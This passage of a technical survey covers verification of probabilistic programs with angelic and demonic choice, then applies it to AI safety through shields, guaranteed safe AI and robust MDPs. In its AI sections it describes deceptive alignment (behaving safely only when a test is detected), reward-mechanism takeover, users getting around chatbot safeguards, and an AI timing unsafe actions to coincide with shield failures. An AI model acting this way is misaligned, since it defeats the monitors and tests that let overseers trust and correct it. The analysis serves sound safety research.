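| while G do S | the least I that equals wp(S, I) where G holds and f elsewhere |

McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, use these rules without the angelic row. The demonic and angelic versions in *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* each use only one of the two rows for open choice. Both rows can also appear in the same program, as in this loop:

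- while x ≥ 0, flip a coin that gives the angel the turn with probability q and the demon the turn otherwise;
- whoever has the turn sets x to x + 1 or to x − 1.

The angel wants the loop to end. The payoff is therefore 1 when x drops below 0, and an endless run earns 0. By the rules, one round turns a guess I into

F(I)(x) = q · max( I(x − 1), I(x + 1) ) + (1 − q) · min( I(x − 1), I(x + 1) ) for x ≥ 0,

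and F(I)(x) = 1 for x < 0. Take q = 0.4 and start at x = 0. Iterating from 0 shows that the angel can end the loop within one round with probability 0.4, within three rounds with probability 0.496 and within five with probability 0.542. These numbers rise towards the value from below.

### Upper bounds by induction

By the induction rule, which goes back to David Park's work in 1969, if F(I) ≤ I at every state, then the least fixed point of F is at most I.

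For q = 0.4, try I(x) = (2/3)^(x+1) for x ≥ 0 and I(x) = 1 for x < 0. This guess falls as x grows, so the angel picks x − 1 and the demon picks x + 1. One round gives

0.4 · (2/3)^x + 0.6 · (2/3)^(x+2) = (2/3)^x · (0.4 + 0.6 · 4/9) = (2/3)^(x+1).

So F(I) = I, and from x = 0 the loop ends with probability at most 2/3.

The rule holds for every mix of minima, maxima and averages because its proof uses only monotonicity. Let m be the pointwise infimum (greatest lower bound) of all guesses I with F(I) ≤ I. For each of these guesses, m ≤ I, so F(m) ≤ F(I) ≤ I. Hence F(m) ≤ m. Applying F again gives F(F(m)) ≤ F(m), so F(m) is also one of the guesses. Therefore m ≤ F(m), and m is a fixed point. Every other fixed point is also one of the guesses, so m is the least. The proof does not depend on the number of states or rounds, so it also covers infinite state spaces and choices with infinitely many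 options.

If Min has finitely many options at each choice, an upper bound also gives Min a strategy, which is to always take the option with the smallest value of I. The value of I then cannot rise on average in any round, whatever Max does. In the example, the demon should always increase x.

### Why lower bounds need more

The reversed rule is false because I ≤ F(I) does not imply that I is at most the least fixed point. In the same loop, the guess I = 1 everywhere satisfies F(I) = I, but the angel can end the loop with probability at most 2/3. Setting I = 1 everywhere amounts to treating endless runs as successes, so it bounds the greatest fixed point from below.

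Unrolling the loop for n rounds always gives a valid lower bound, such as the 0.542 above, but it may be loose. Induction gives a lower bound under two extra conditions: I is bounded, and Max has a strategy that, whatever Min does, keeps I from falling on average and ends the loop with probability 1. Under that strategy and any reply by Min, the expected value of I after n rounds is at least its starting value. Runs that have ended contribute at most their payoff to this expected value, and runs still going contribute at most the upper bound on I times their probability, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. The expected payoff is therefore at least the starting value of I. McIver and colleagues compare a rule of this kind to the classical pattern in which partial correctness (any result is correct) plus termination gives total correctness.

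The same strategy must both preserve the guess and end the game. In the earlier game on s and t, where endless runs are worth 0, going to t preserves the guess of 0.6 and stopping at s ends the game, but neither move does both, and the value is only 0.3.

The bound on I matters too. Suppose a gambler's stake x starts at 1, and each round a fair coin either doubles it or sets it to 0 and ends the loop. The guess I = x stays the same on average, and the loop ends with probability 1, but the gambler always finishes with nothing. The *optional stopping theorem* from probability theory allows some unbounded guesses. One version requires a finite expected number of rounds and a fixed limit on the average size of the change in I per round. The gambler's loop meets the first condition, since it lasts two rounds on average, but fails the second because the change in I grows with the stake. *Programmatic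 Strategy Synthesis* extends a rule of this kind to programs with open choices, a problem that earlier work by Hark and colleagues had left open.

The bounded rule can show that 2/3 is the exact value for q = 0.4. Adding a second exit at x = 20 that pays nothing can only lower the value, so any lower bound for the new loop also holds for the original. The new loop ends with probability 1 if the angel always decreases x, because the angel eventually gets enough turns in a row to reach an exit. The guess (2/3)^(x+1) − (2/3)^21 meets the rule's conditions, so the value from x = 0 is at least 2/3 − (2/3)^21, or about 0.6665. Moving the extra exit further away brings the bound as close to 2/3 as desired.

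### Certificates for termination

Whether the loop ends depends on how often the angel gets the turn. With best play from x = 0, the results are:

| q | Outcome | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | ends after 5 rounds on average | 5(x + 1) |
| 0.5 | ends with probability 1, but the average number of rounds is infinite | x + 1 |
| 0.4 | ends with probability 2/3 | (2/3)^(x+1) |

The certificate for q = 0.6 is a *ranking supermartingale*. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. A ranking supermartingale is bounded below and falls on average by at least a fixed amount in every round until the loop ends. Because it measures remaining time, the angel now minimises and the demon maximises:

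0.6 · min(5x, 5x + 10) + 0.4 · max(5x, 5x + 10) = 5x + 4,

which is 1 less than 5(x + 1). This is the upper-bound rule again, with every round costing 1, so the angel can hold the expected number of rounds from x = 0 to 5.

It also bounds the chance of a long run. Each round changes 5(x + 1) by exactly 5 and lowers it by at least 1 on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how likely a sum of limited random changes is to stray far from its average, then gives a probability of at most e^(−n/50) that the loop lasts more than n rounds. For n = 500, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

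No ranking supermartingale exists for q = 0.5, because one would imply a finite average number of rounds, and the average here is infinite. McIver and colleagues prove a rule that covers this case. It requires a non-negative function V that never rises on average and is 0 only when the loop has ended. In each round, V must also fall by at least d(V) with probability at least p(V), where d and p are positive functions that never increase as V grows. Once the angel commits to decreasing x, V = x + 1 meets these conditions with d = 1 and p = ½, whatever the demon does.

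*Repulsing supermartingales* show that a run probably avoids certain states. They fall on average while the run continues and are highest at the states to avoid. The player who wants to avoid those states minimises, and the other player maximises. Suppose that q = 0.6 and that the program hangs forever if x reaches 10. With best play by both sides, x − 10 falls by 0.2 per round on average, so the run tends to drift away from 10. To turn this drift into a probability, use (3/2)^(x−10), which is 1 at x = 10 and stays constant on average:

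0.6 · (2/3) + 0.4 · (3/2) = 1.

By the upper-bound rule, the program hangs with probability at most (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. The ranking supermartingale shows that all other runs end with probability 1. The angel can therefore make the program terminate with probability at least 98.2% (the exact figure is about 99.4%). The two certificates can be combined because the angel uses the same strategy in both, always decreasing x. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) treats lower bounds on the probability of termination as the natural generalisation of asking whether a program terminates with probability 1.

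### Finding ranking functions automatically

The loop with q = 0.6 comes from *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs*, by Chatterjee, Fu, Novotný and Hasheminezhad. Their language has real-valued variables, linear arithmetic, loops, random values, and branches labelled "angel", "demon" or "prob(p)". Their algorithm takes a program and a linear *invariant*, a set of inequalities describing which variable values can occur at each point of the program. It searches for a ranking supermartingale that is linear in the variables at each point.

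The algorithm writes the ranking function with unknown coefficients, such as ax + b. The required decrease is then a condition on a and b that must hold for every x. Farkas' lemma converts this condition into finitely many linear constraints on the coefficients and some extra unknowns.

Demonic choices fit this scheme because the function has to decrease under every option, which only adds constraints. At an angelic choice, only one option has to work, and which one works may depend on x. Suppose the two options miss the required decrease by d₁(x) and d₂(x), so that an option works where its amount is at most 0. By Motzkin's transposition theorem, some option works at every possible x exactly when there are weights w₁, w₂ ≥ 0, not both 0, such that w₁d₁(x) + w₂d₂(x) ≤ 0 for every possible x. The weights are unknown and multiply the function's unknown coefficients, so the constraints become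 quadratic.

Deciding whether a program has a linear ranking supermartingale takes polynomial time without angelic choice. With angelic choice, the problem is NP-hard and solvable in polynomial space. Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues prove the hardness using programs that have neither probabilistic nor demonic choice. Each program has one loop in which the angel sets every variable of a logical formula to 0 or 1, and the loop ends once the formula is true. Finding a ranking function for such a program amounts to finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

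These results concern the existence of a linear ranking function, and a program without one may still terminate. For programs that have one, approximating the expected running time is PSPACE-hard, even if they use no probability or nondeterminism.

The experiments cover five random walks, three with demonic choice and none with angelic choice. The solver needed at most 0.02 seconds for each one. One walk moves towards 0 with probability 0.7 and away with probability 0.3. The bound on its expected running time is 46 steps from a distance of 5 and 83.5 from a distance of 10, so it grows by 7.5 steps per unit of distance. That slope is exactly right if each round takes three steps (the loop test, the coin and the assignment), since the walk gets closer by 0.4 per round on average. In a queue model where a demon chooses the type of each task, the bound is 40 steps for 5 waiting tasks and about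 173 for 25. The experiments support the method for demonic programs, but they don't show how well quadratic constraints work in practice.

### From a proof to a strategy

A proof that an angel can achieve something must compare the angel's options, and the comparison shows which option to take. Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues use this fact in their soundness proof, where the angel always picks the option with the smallest ranking value. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, by Batz, Biskup, Katoen and Winkler, turns it into a way to rewrite programs:

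1. The user annotates each loop with a formula I strong enough to prove the desired bound.
2. The method works backwards through the loop body, with I as the payoff at its end. This gives a formula for the worth of each option at each open choice.
3. It strengthens the condition on each option, so that the program can take the option only where its worth is at least as good as the others'.
4. Any way of resolving the remaining ties meets the bound.

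Suppose a program sets x to either y or z, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to set x to 0 or double it. The aim is to minimize the expected final value of x. Before the flip, this value is ½ · 0 + ½ · 2x = x, so the two options give y and z. The rewritten program allows x := y exactly when y ≤ z and x := z exactly when y ≥ z, so it allows both when y = z.

A larger example is a version of Nim. Two players take turns removing one, two or three tokens from a table, and whoever takes the last token loses. One player moves at random and the program controls the other. The rewritten program takes one token if the number left has remainder 2 when divided by 4, two if the remainder is 3, and three if it is 0. Each of these moves leaves the opponent a number with remainder 1. If the program faces remainder 1, it may make any of the three moves. Batz and colleagues prove that any strategy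 that follows these conditions wins with probability at least 2/3, for any number of tokens. A random opponent who moves first leaves the program a number with remainder 1 at most a third of the time.

The method does not find or check the formula I. It also assumes that all open choices are of the same kind, but the comparison of options works in a mixed program too. In the loop with q = 0.6, decreasing x makes the ranking function 5x and increasing x makes it 5x + 10, so the angel keeps only the decrease. The resulting program has only probabilistic and demonic choices, and a tool for demonic programs can check it independently.

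Max may have no optimal strategy in an infinite system. Batz and colleagues cite a 1969 theorem by Ornstein for maximising in programs with countably many states. If the largest expected payoff is finite from every starting state, then for any ε > 0 a single memoryless strategy without randomisation achieves at least 1 − ε times that payoff from all of them. Minimising is easier because an optimal strategy of this kind always exists.

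### The Caesar verifier

Caesar is an open-source tool that checks such proofs. It first appeared in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (2023), as about 10,000 lines of Rust code. On programs from the literature, including some with loops and recursion without a fixed limit, it took 0.2 seconds on average and at most 2.3 seconds.

*Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the Caesar tool. Its language, HeyVL, allows chance, demonic choice and angelic choice in the same program, so a user can write a two-player stochastic game directly. A separate proof shows that the backward rules and the game agree for HeyVL programs. The user states an upper or lower bound and picks a proof rule for each loop. Caesar works backwards through the program, turns the claim into a formula about all states, and passes the formula to Z3, an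 automatic solver for logic and arithmetic. Z3 may confirm the claim, produce a counterexample or fail to decide.

One example is a protocol that sends n packets over a channel that loses 1% of messages, with up to t attempts per packet. Caesar checks that the probability of failure is at most 1 − (1 − 0.01^t)^n. For t = 3 and n = 100, this bound is about 1 in 10,000. The same proof covers every t and n.

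The proof rule must suit both the claim and the treatment of endless runs. The main pairings are:

| Endless runs count as | To prove an upper bound | To prove a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least fixed point) | induction | unrolling, optional stopping, termination rules |
| 1 (greatest fixed point) | unrolling | induction |

Induction and unrolling swap places in the second row because the proof of the induction rule also works with every inequality reversed. Refuting a claim requires the opposite kind of rule. For example, refuting an upper bound requires a lower bound that exceeds it. If a user pairs a rule with the wrong kind of claim, Caesar warns that the result may be unsound.

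A failed check does not always mean the claim is false, because the chosen formula may be too weak. Caesar now looks for a small set of program statements that is enough to cause the failure. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025) develops this technique, called *slicing*. Slicing can also show that part of a program is unnecessary for a successful proof, for instance that a loop could be a single "if".

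The 2026 version can also pass some programs to Storm, a tool that computes expected values for finite models and needs no proof rules. This route produces MDPs, so it does not cover programs in which both players have choices. Schröer and colleagues report no new timings because, they say, the field lacks a stable set of test problems. Their case studies include random walks and randomised protocols for distributed systems, but they present none of them as a game between an angel and a demon.

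The user still has to find the formula for each loop. If the program and formulas use only linear arithmetic, checking a proposed formula by induction or unrolling is decidable. But no tool can give an answer for every program, since deciding whether a program terminates with probability 1 is harder than the halting problem. Schröer and colleagues plan to add automatic searches for loop formulas, including some that use language models.

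## Choices that belong to the AI system

Caesar lets its users mark each nondeterministic choice in a program as angelic or demonic. When an AI system makes some of these choices, someone has to decide how to mark them, and that decision determines what a successful proof means.

This section uses the example of an AI system that can do a task with a careful action or a fast one. The environment then sets the probability of harm to 0.01 or 0.02 after the careful action, and to 0.001 or 0.3 after the fast one. The angel minimises this probability and the demon maximises it. The environment is always demonic here, so the probability of harm is 0.02 after the careful action and 0.3 after the fast one.

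### Five treatments and their claims

If the AI is angelic, the worst-case harm is min(0.02, 0.3) = 0.02. This proves that a safe *policy* (the usual machine learning term for a strategy) exists for the task, whichever AI is installed. The angelic calculation is most informative when the worst-case harm exceeds the limit. If the limit were 0.015, no policy could meet it, so training a better AI would not help.

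The analyst can also put the AI's actual policy into the model. If the AI takes the fast action with probability q, the worst-case harm is

(1 − q) × 0.02 + q × 0.3 = 0.02 + 0.28q.

An AI that is careful 90% of the time has q = 0.1 and a worst-case harm of 0.048, a claim that applies only to this policy.

If the AI's choices are treated as demonic, the worst-case harm is 0.3. This bound holds for every policy the AI could follow, including one that a developer later retrains or an attacker hijacks.

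Testing gives a statistical claim. Suppose testers watch 300 runs and the AI takes the careful action every time. If it took the fast action independently with probability q in each run, the probability of seeing no fast actions would be (1 − q)^300, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 0.01. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that q is at most 0.01 and that the worst-case harm is at most 0.0228. They need to count actions rather than accidents, because accident counts can make the fast action look safer. If the test environment always gives the milder reply, the fast action causes harm in one run in 1,000 and the careful one in one run in 100.

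The bound of 0.0228 also assumes that the AI behaves in deployment as it did in the tests. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing cannot easily rule out *deceptive alignment*, where a system detects a test and behaves differently outside it. An AI that is careful only when it detects a test would pass all 300 runs but have a worst-case harm of 0.3 in deployment. Ordinary users can also find inputs that testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release.

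| The AI's choices | What the analysis supports | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|
| angelic | a safe policy exists | 0.02 |
| fixed, 90% careful | this policy is this safe | 0.048 |
| demonic | any policy is at least this safe | 0.3 |
| sampled in 300 clean tests | behaviour like that in the tests is this safe | 0.0228, with 95% confidence |
| made to maximise the AI's own objective | an AI that pursues this objective is this safe | 0.02 or 0.3, depending on the objective |

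### An AI with its own objective

To explain the last row, suppose the AI earns 1 for finishing fast and 0.8 for finishing carefully, minus a penalty of k times the probability of harm. If it plans for the worst reply, the fast action is worth 1 − 0.3k and the careful one 0.8 − 0.02k. It goes fast when k is below 5/7, and the probability of harm is 0.3. Above 5/7 it is careful, and the probability of harm is 0.02. If it expects the milder replies, it compares 1 − 0.001k with 0.8 − 0.01k and goes fast however large k is. The analyst therefore has to know both the AI's objective and its beliefs about its environment.

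This game is not zero-sum, because the AI cares about speed and harm while the environment cares only about harm. Such a game need not have a value in the sense used so far, so game theorists look for *equilibria*, pairs of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A game can have several equilibria with different amounts of harm. At k = 5/7 the AI is indifferent, and the harm can be anything from 0.02 to 0.3.

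The error bound for zero-sum games also fails. Raising k from 0.71 to 0.72 changes the AI's payoffs by at most 0.003 but changes the harm by 0.28.

A cautious analyst can allow for mistakes about the objective by letting the AI choose demonically among all actions within some margin of its best one. With k = 1, the careful action is worth 0.78 to the AI and the fast one 0.7. A margin of 0.05 leaves only the careful action, while a margin of 0.1 includes both, so the result is 0.3 again. A large enough margin includes every action, which makes the AI's choice fully demonic.

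A human and an AI can also share one reward, as in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. Both choosers are then angelic, but only the human knows what the reward is. The problem is hard because the AI has to learn the reward from what the human does. A guarantee that treats the AI as angelic depends on the AI actually maximising the shared reward. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI may fail to take on the goals its designers specify, even when the specification is right.

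### When the AI and the environment merge

If the AI and the environment are both demonic, the worst-case probability of harm is max(max(0.01, 0.02), max(0.001, 0.3)) = 0.3. A single opponent making both choices would give the same result, so the game reduces to an MDP and the duality theorem applies again. A single convex set of distributions then describes the model, in this case those that give harm a probability between 0.001 and 0.3. Fixing the AI's policy also leaves only one chooser, so a single convex set describes that model too.

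Treating the AI as fixed or demonic lets us add safety bounds. Suppose an AI has two actions, one that always leaks data and one that always causes an outage. If the AI is angelic, the worst-case probability of each accident is 0, since the AI can avoid either one. Two teams could then correctly prove that leaks and outages each have worst-case probability 0, even though one of them is certain to happen. If the AI is fixed or demonic, the probability of at least one accident is at most the sum of the two bounds, because a maximum over one set is sublinear.

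Merging the AI and the environment into one imaginary opponent can make the bound too pessimistic, because that opponent knows everything that either of them knows. If the real AI and environment can't see each other's information, they may be unable to coordinate as well as the bound assumes, like the two helpers in the CHSH game when neither sees the other's room.

Designing a safe policy still requires the full game, because the designer looks for actions that minimise what the environment maximises. If the design tool outputs the policy with a certificate of the kind described in the previous section, the checker needs to consider only the environment's choices.

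### Proving one policy safe and deploying another

The angelic claim in the example is that the AI can keep the probability of harm at 0.02. Suppose an engineer proves this and then deploys a trained network that is careful 90% of the time. The network's worst-case probability of harm is 0.048, 2.4 times the proven number, even though the proof is correct. Over ten such tasks, with the worst reply each time, the chance of at least one harm is 18% for the careful policy, 39% for the network, and 97% for an AI that always goes fast.

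This mistake is easy to make because the angelic choice is part of the model, while the trained network is a separate file that doesn't appear in the proof. The mistake can also happen after a developer proves something about the right network. If the developer then trains the network further, the proof covers only the old policy. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) objects to "train-then-verify" methods partly for this reason. He considers them brittle when agents have to keep adapting, and wants verification to run alongside learning.

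An engineer can close the gap by deploying the policy that the proof supplies, or by redoing the proof for the network. Either way, the guarantee covers only one policy. Alternatively, the engineer can let the AI choose freely among actions that the proof already covers.

### Shields

A *shield* is a component that restricts an AI to a set of permitted actions at each state. It adds a third party to the game. The designer first chooses the permitted sets, the AI then acts within them, and the environment replies. With harm as the payoff, the number that the designer can guarantee is

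min over permitted sets D of ( max over actions a in D of ( max over replies of the harm ) ).

The set containing only the careful action gives 0.02, and any set containing the fast action gives 0.3. The designer can therefore guarantee 0.02 by choosing the first set. This is the same number as in the angelic treatment, but it now holds for any AI. The formula still contains an angelic choice, which the designer makes.

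For safety alone, one permitted action per state would be enough, since permitting more actions never lowers the maximum harm. Designers permit more so that the AI can be useful. If a third action has a harm of 0.005 or 0.018 and the limit is 0.02, the shield can permit both it and the careful action, and the AI can pick whichever does the job better.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and may try dangerous actions. Their shield enforces a rule written in temporal logic, either by giving the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or by watching its decisions and correcting only those that would break the rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the first a *pre-shield* and the second a *post-shield*, and derives both from winning strategies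 of a game.

In that game, the controller picks an action and the environment picks the next state. The *winning region* is the largest set of safe states in which the controller always has an action that keeps the run in the set, whatever the environment does. Like the other properties that require staying safe forever, it is a greatest fixed point. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the run in the region, so an AI that starts inside never leaves. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) describes such a shield as minimally interfering, because it disables an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

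No AI can break this guarantee within the model, and the shield never overrules an AI that would have been safe without it. But the shield blocks every action with any chance of a bad outcome, so in the harm example it would block both actions.

### Shields that accept some risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that lets an agent take some risk. For each action, the shield uses the lowest probability of harm that is still achievable after taking it. The shield permits the action if δ times this probability is at most the lowest probability achievable from the current state, where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. In tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents violated safety less often and needed orders of magnitude fewer training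 episodes.

Jansen and colleagues call the other moving agents in their models adversaries, but they estimate probabilities for these agents' moves from observed behaviour, so only the AI has choices and none are demonic. In the harm example, if the environment gave the milder reply in 97% of observations, the careful action would have a harm of 0.0103 and the fast one 0.00997, so a shield with δ = 1 would block the careful action.

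The rule has another weakness, unrelated to the environment. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two decisions in a row. At each decision the AI can take a risky action, which causes harm with probability 0.1, or a safe one. Afterwards there is an unavoidable 0.1 chance of harm. The total probability of harm is 0.19 with one risky action and 0.271 with two, so if the limit is 0.2, the AI may take one risk but not both. At δ = 0.5, the shield of Jansen and colleagues permits both, because it checks each risky action separately and half of 0.19 is less than the unavoidable 0.1. A shield that keeps to the limit has to remember whether the AI has already taken a risk.

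*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield without such a memory. The shield normally permits an action if some continuation stays safe for the next h steps with high enough probability. The paper acknowledges that a run can therefore reach a state where no action qualifies. The shield then permits only actions close to the safest one.

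Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model for which no shield, even one with memory, can both keep every AI within the limit and leave alone every AI already within it. Their example has five states and a limit of 0.5. A fair coin is tossed, and after either result the AI can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. An AI that does harm only after heads is within the limit, and so is an AI that does harm only after tails. A shield that leaves both alone has to permit harm after either result, so it also permits an AI that does harm after both, with a total probability of 1. The shield has information only about the coin's result and the AI's next action, not about what the AI would have done after the other result.

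The designer therefore has to make an assumption about the branch that didn't happen. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the AI would have behaved as safely as possible there, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst. In the coin model, the optimistic shield permits harm after either result, so an AI can do harm every time, while the pessimistic shield never permits it. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the zero-risk shield, and the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

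As a third option, the designer could divide the allowance in advance. The shield could permit harm with probability up to p after heads and up to 1 − p after tails, which gives at most ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for any AI. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated* because it can't permit any further policy without breaking the limit. Saturated shields always exist, but there are many of them, and no known general algorithm finds one. Heck and colleagues approach one by adding choices from a log of past runs whenever the enlarged shield is still safe. The resulting shields permitted significantly more than the safe alternatives, though building a permissive one can need a very large log.

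Heck and colleagues change the shield only between runs, and they prove that changing it during a run can let unsafe policies through. In the coin model, a designer who waited for the coin could grant the whole allowance to whichever side came up, and the AI could then do harm in every run. The designer therefore has to choose before the coin is tossed, as the guesser did in the coin-guessing game.

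A certificate is another way to divide the allowance. It is a nonnegative function I that is at least 1 wherever harm has occurred. The shield permits a choice by the AI if, under the environment's worst reply, the expected value of I after the choice is no higher than its current value. Both the AI and the environment can then be treated as demonic, since neither can raise I on average, and by the upper-bound rule from the previous section the probability of harm is at most the value of I at the start. In the coin model, setting I to ½ at the start, to p after heads and to 1 − p after tails gives the saturated shield again. This works only if I permits at least one action in every state, and any slack that a designer puts into I at one state is no longer available at another.

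Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, built a system with all three parties, including an adversary who may respond to the controller's input. A supervisor checks each input from the untrusted AI and accepts it only while the probability of a violation stays below a set limit. Otherwise, a *safety advisor* supplies the input most likely to keep the system safe. The limit holds over a fixed number of steps, whatever strategy the adversary uses. They tested the system on a real quadrotor, controlled by a neural network, that followed a moving ground vehicle.

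### Two research programmes and their choosers

Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of methods that use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee. In their formal definition, the AI is a fixed policy that maps each history of observations and actions to a distribution over actions. The world model returns a set of distributions for each state and action, and the verifier evaluates the policy against that model. For people, whose behaviour no model predicts well, they suggest defining a set of possible behaviours and checking the safety specification for each one. This treats the environment's choices as demonic and the AI's policy as given.

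Elsewhere in the same paper, they say a core feature of the approach is that the AI cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier has to approve every output. Such a system is a shield, which treats the AI's proposals as demonic choices and does not require analysing its policy. This fits their remark that the approach is neutral about how the AI was produced. They count checks before deployment and checks during operation as parts of one programme, but a proof about a fixed policy no longer holds once the policy changes, while a proof about the verifier still holds however the AI changes.

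*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a funding programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The specification contains a variable for the AI controller, which engineers fill with a trained neural network, so the controller is fixed before anyone checks a proof about it. One proposed method searches adversarially over the model's nondeterministic variables to find the worst case. A backup policy with stronger guarantees but poorer performance takes over when verification of the main policy fails.

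The programme uses AI systems in two more roles, each with its own choices. In one, they search for proofs. A small, formally verified program checks every proof, so a hostile prover can waste time or withhold a proof but can't get a false claim accepted. Soundness therefore holds even if the prover's choices are demonic, but finding a proof depends on angelic choices.

Other AI systems help write the world model, and a proof checker cannot detect what they leave out. Suppose an AI drafts the model for the harm example and omits the 0.3 reply. The fast action then has a worst-case harm of 0.001 in the model, and a flawless proof can establish that figure. To address this, Dalrymple requires teams of humans to audit the models, which must therefore be readable by people. Safety then depends on how well humans can review a large model that an AI helped write, and the thesis gives no measured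 rate of the errors they would miss.

### Whether to treat a capable AI as hostile

Treating an AI as demonic means making no assumption about its motives. The main attraction is that the guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how the AI works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for building systems this way. In established safety engineering, critical software typically has to fail less than once in a billion demands, and testing alone can't support such a claim. Engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the software works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore guard the AI with simpler, well-understood components and rely on only weak assumptions about the AI itself. They regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

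An analyst who assumes that an AI system will keep to its permitted scope by itself could also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how an AI trained on human feedback could earn the most reward by taking control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what people want, and they cite studies in which existing systems showed similar behaviour. An AI could do this without trying to do harm.

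The usual objection to the demonic treatment is that its bounds are too pessimistic. The bound in the example is 0.3, although the AI may almost always be careful. For an AI that can write and run arbitrary code, the worst policy can do nearly anything, so the bound will be close to 1. A shield improves the bound only if the designer can list the actions, predict their consequences, and still leave the AI enough actions to do useful work. Delgrange notes that current methods either need an accurate model of the safety-relevant part of the environment, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

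The demonic treatment can also be too optimistic because it covers every choice in the model but no others. If the AI finds a third action that the designer never listed, with a harm of 0.5, then neither the bound of 0.3 nor the shield's 0.02 holds. This problem is more serious with a capable AI, which is more likely to find such actions. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a related difficulty. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are and usually needs machine learning to detect them, so part of the guard is as opaque as the system it guards.

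An analyst can partly trust the AI by combining a limited claim about its behaviour with a limited claim about the shield. Suppose the shield fails to recognise the fast action 5% of the time and otherwise replaces it with the careful one. If the AI always tries the fast action, the worst-case harm is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.034. If tests show that the AI tries it only 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent of the shield's failures, the fast action gets through in 0.5% of runs and the harm is 0.0214.

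That calculation assumes that the AI's attempts are independent of the shield's failures. An AI that can tell when the shield is failing could save its attempts for those moments. It would still try the fast action in no more than 10% of runs, but every failure of the shield would coincide with an attempt, and the harm would be 0.034 again. Independence may also fail when one AI guards another, since two systems with similar training may fail on the same inputs. An analyst who has no evidence of independence should use the higher number.

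## Choices that belong to the environment

In the harm example, the environment had two possible replies to each action, and the analyst assumed the worse one. The environment could stand for another agent, such as an attacker or a driver in the next lane, who sees what the system does and reacts. It could also stand for a probability that nobody knows exactly, such as the failure rate of a part, or for a detail that the analyst left out to keep the model small. Analysts often model all three as one hostile player, but a failure rate doesn't react to anything, and the system may be able to see a detail that the model omits. The bound is too loose if the hostile player has more power than the thing it stands for, and it can be false if the player has less.

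### Two tosses of an unknown coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and someone tosses it twice. If p is the same for both tosses, the probability of exactly one head is 2p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.48 at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 to 0.5 at p = 0.5.

Now suppose a hostile player chooses the bias and may change it after seeing the first toss. Researchers call this player *nature*. To make exactly one head as unlikely as possible, nature sets the bias to 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, so the second toss differs from the first with probability 0.4. A helpful nature would swap the two biases, raising this probability to 0.6.

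If nature can change the bias but can't see the first result, the most it can do is use 0.4 for one toss and 0.6 for the other. The probability is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52.

| When nature sets the bias | Probability of exactly one head |
|---|---|
| once, for both tosses | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| before each toss, without seeing the first result | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| before each toss, after seeing the first result | 0.40 to 0.60 |

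The top row is the right one for a single coin of unknown manufacture. The bottom row describes an opponent who swaps coins between tosses. Its bounds are also valid for the single coin, but they give an interval ten times as wide.

### Rectangular sets

A *robust MDP* is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in some *uncertainty set*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game in which the agent picks actions and nature picks probabilities from the set.

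In the coin example, a toss can happen in three situations: at the start, after heads and after tails. Nature therefore chooses three probabilities, one for each situation. If each can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 regardless of the others, the possible choices form a cube. If the coin has only one bias, the three probabilities must be equal, and the possible choices form the cube's diagonal. An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if nature can choose the probabilities in each situation independently, which makes the set a product of smaller sets. The cube is rectangular, but the diagonal isn't, because choosing one probability there determines the other two.

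A set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if nature chooses independently for every pair of a state and an action. It is *s-rectangular* if nature chooses independently in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Suppose an agent calls heads or tails and wins if the next toss matches. The two actions are linked because one bias determines the chance of winning with either call. If nature hears the call before it sets the bias, the agent wins with probability 0.4. If nature has to set the bias first, the agent can call at random and win with probability 0.5. Suilen and colleagues give a similar example, in which the agent expects a reward of 55 if nature sees the action before choosing and 75 if it doesn't. They add that papers on s-rectangular sets often don't state which of the two they assume.

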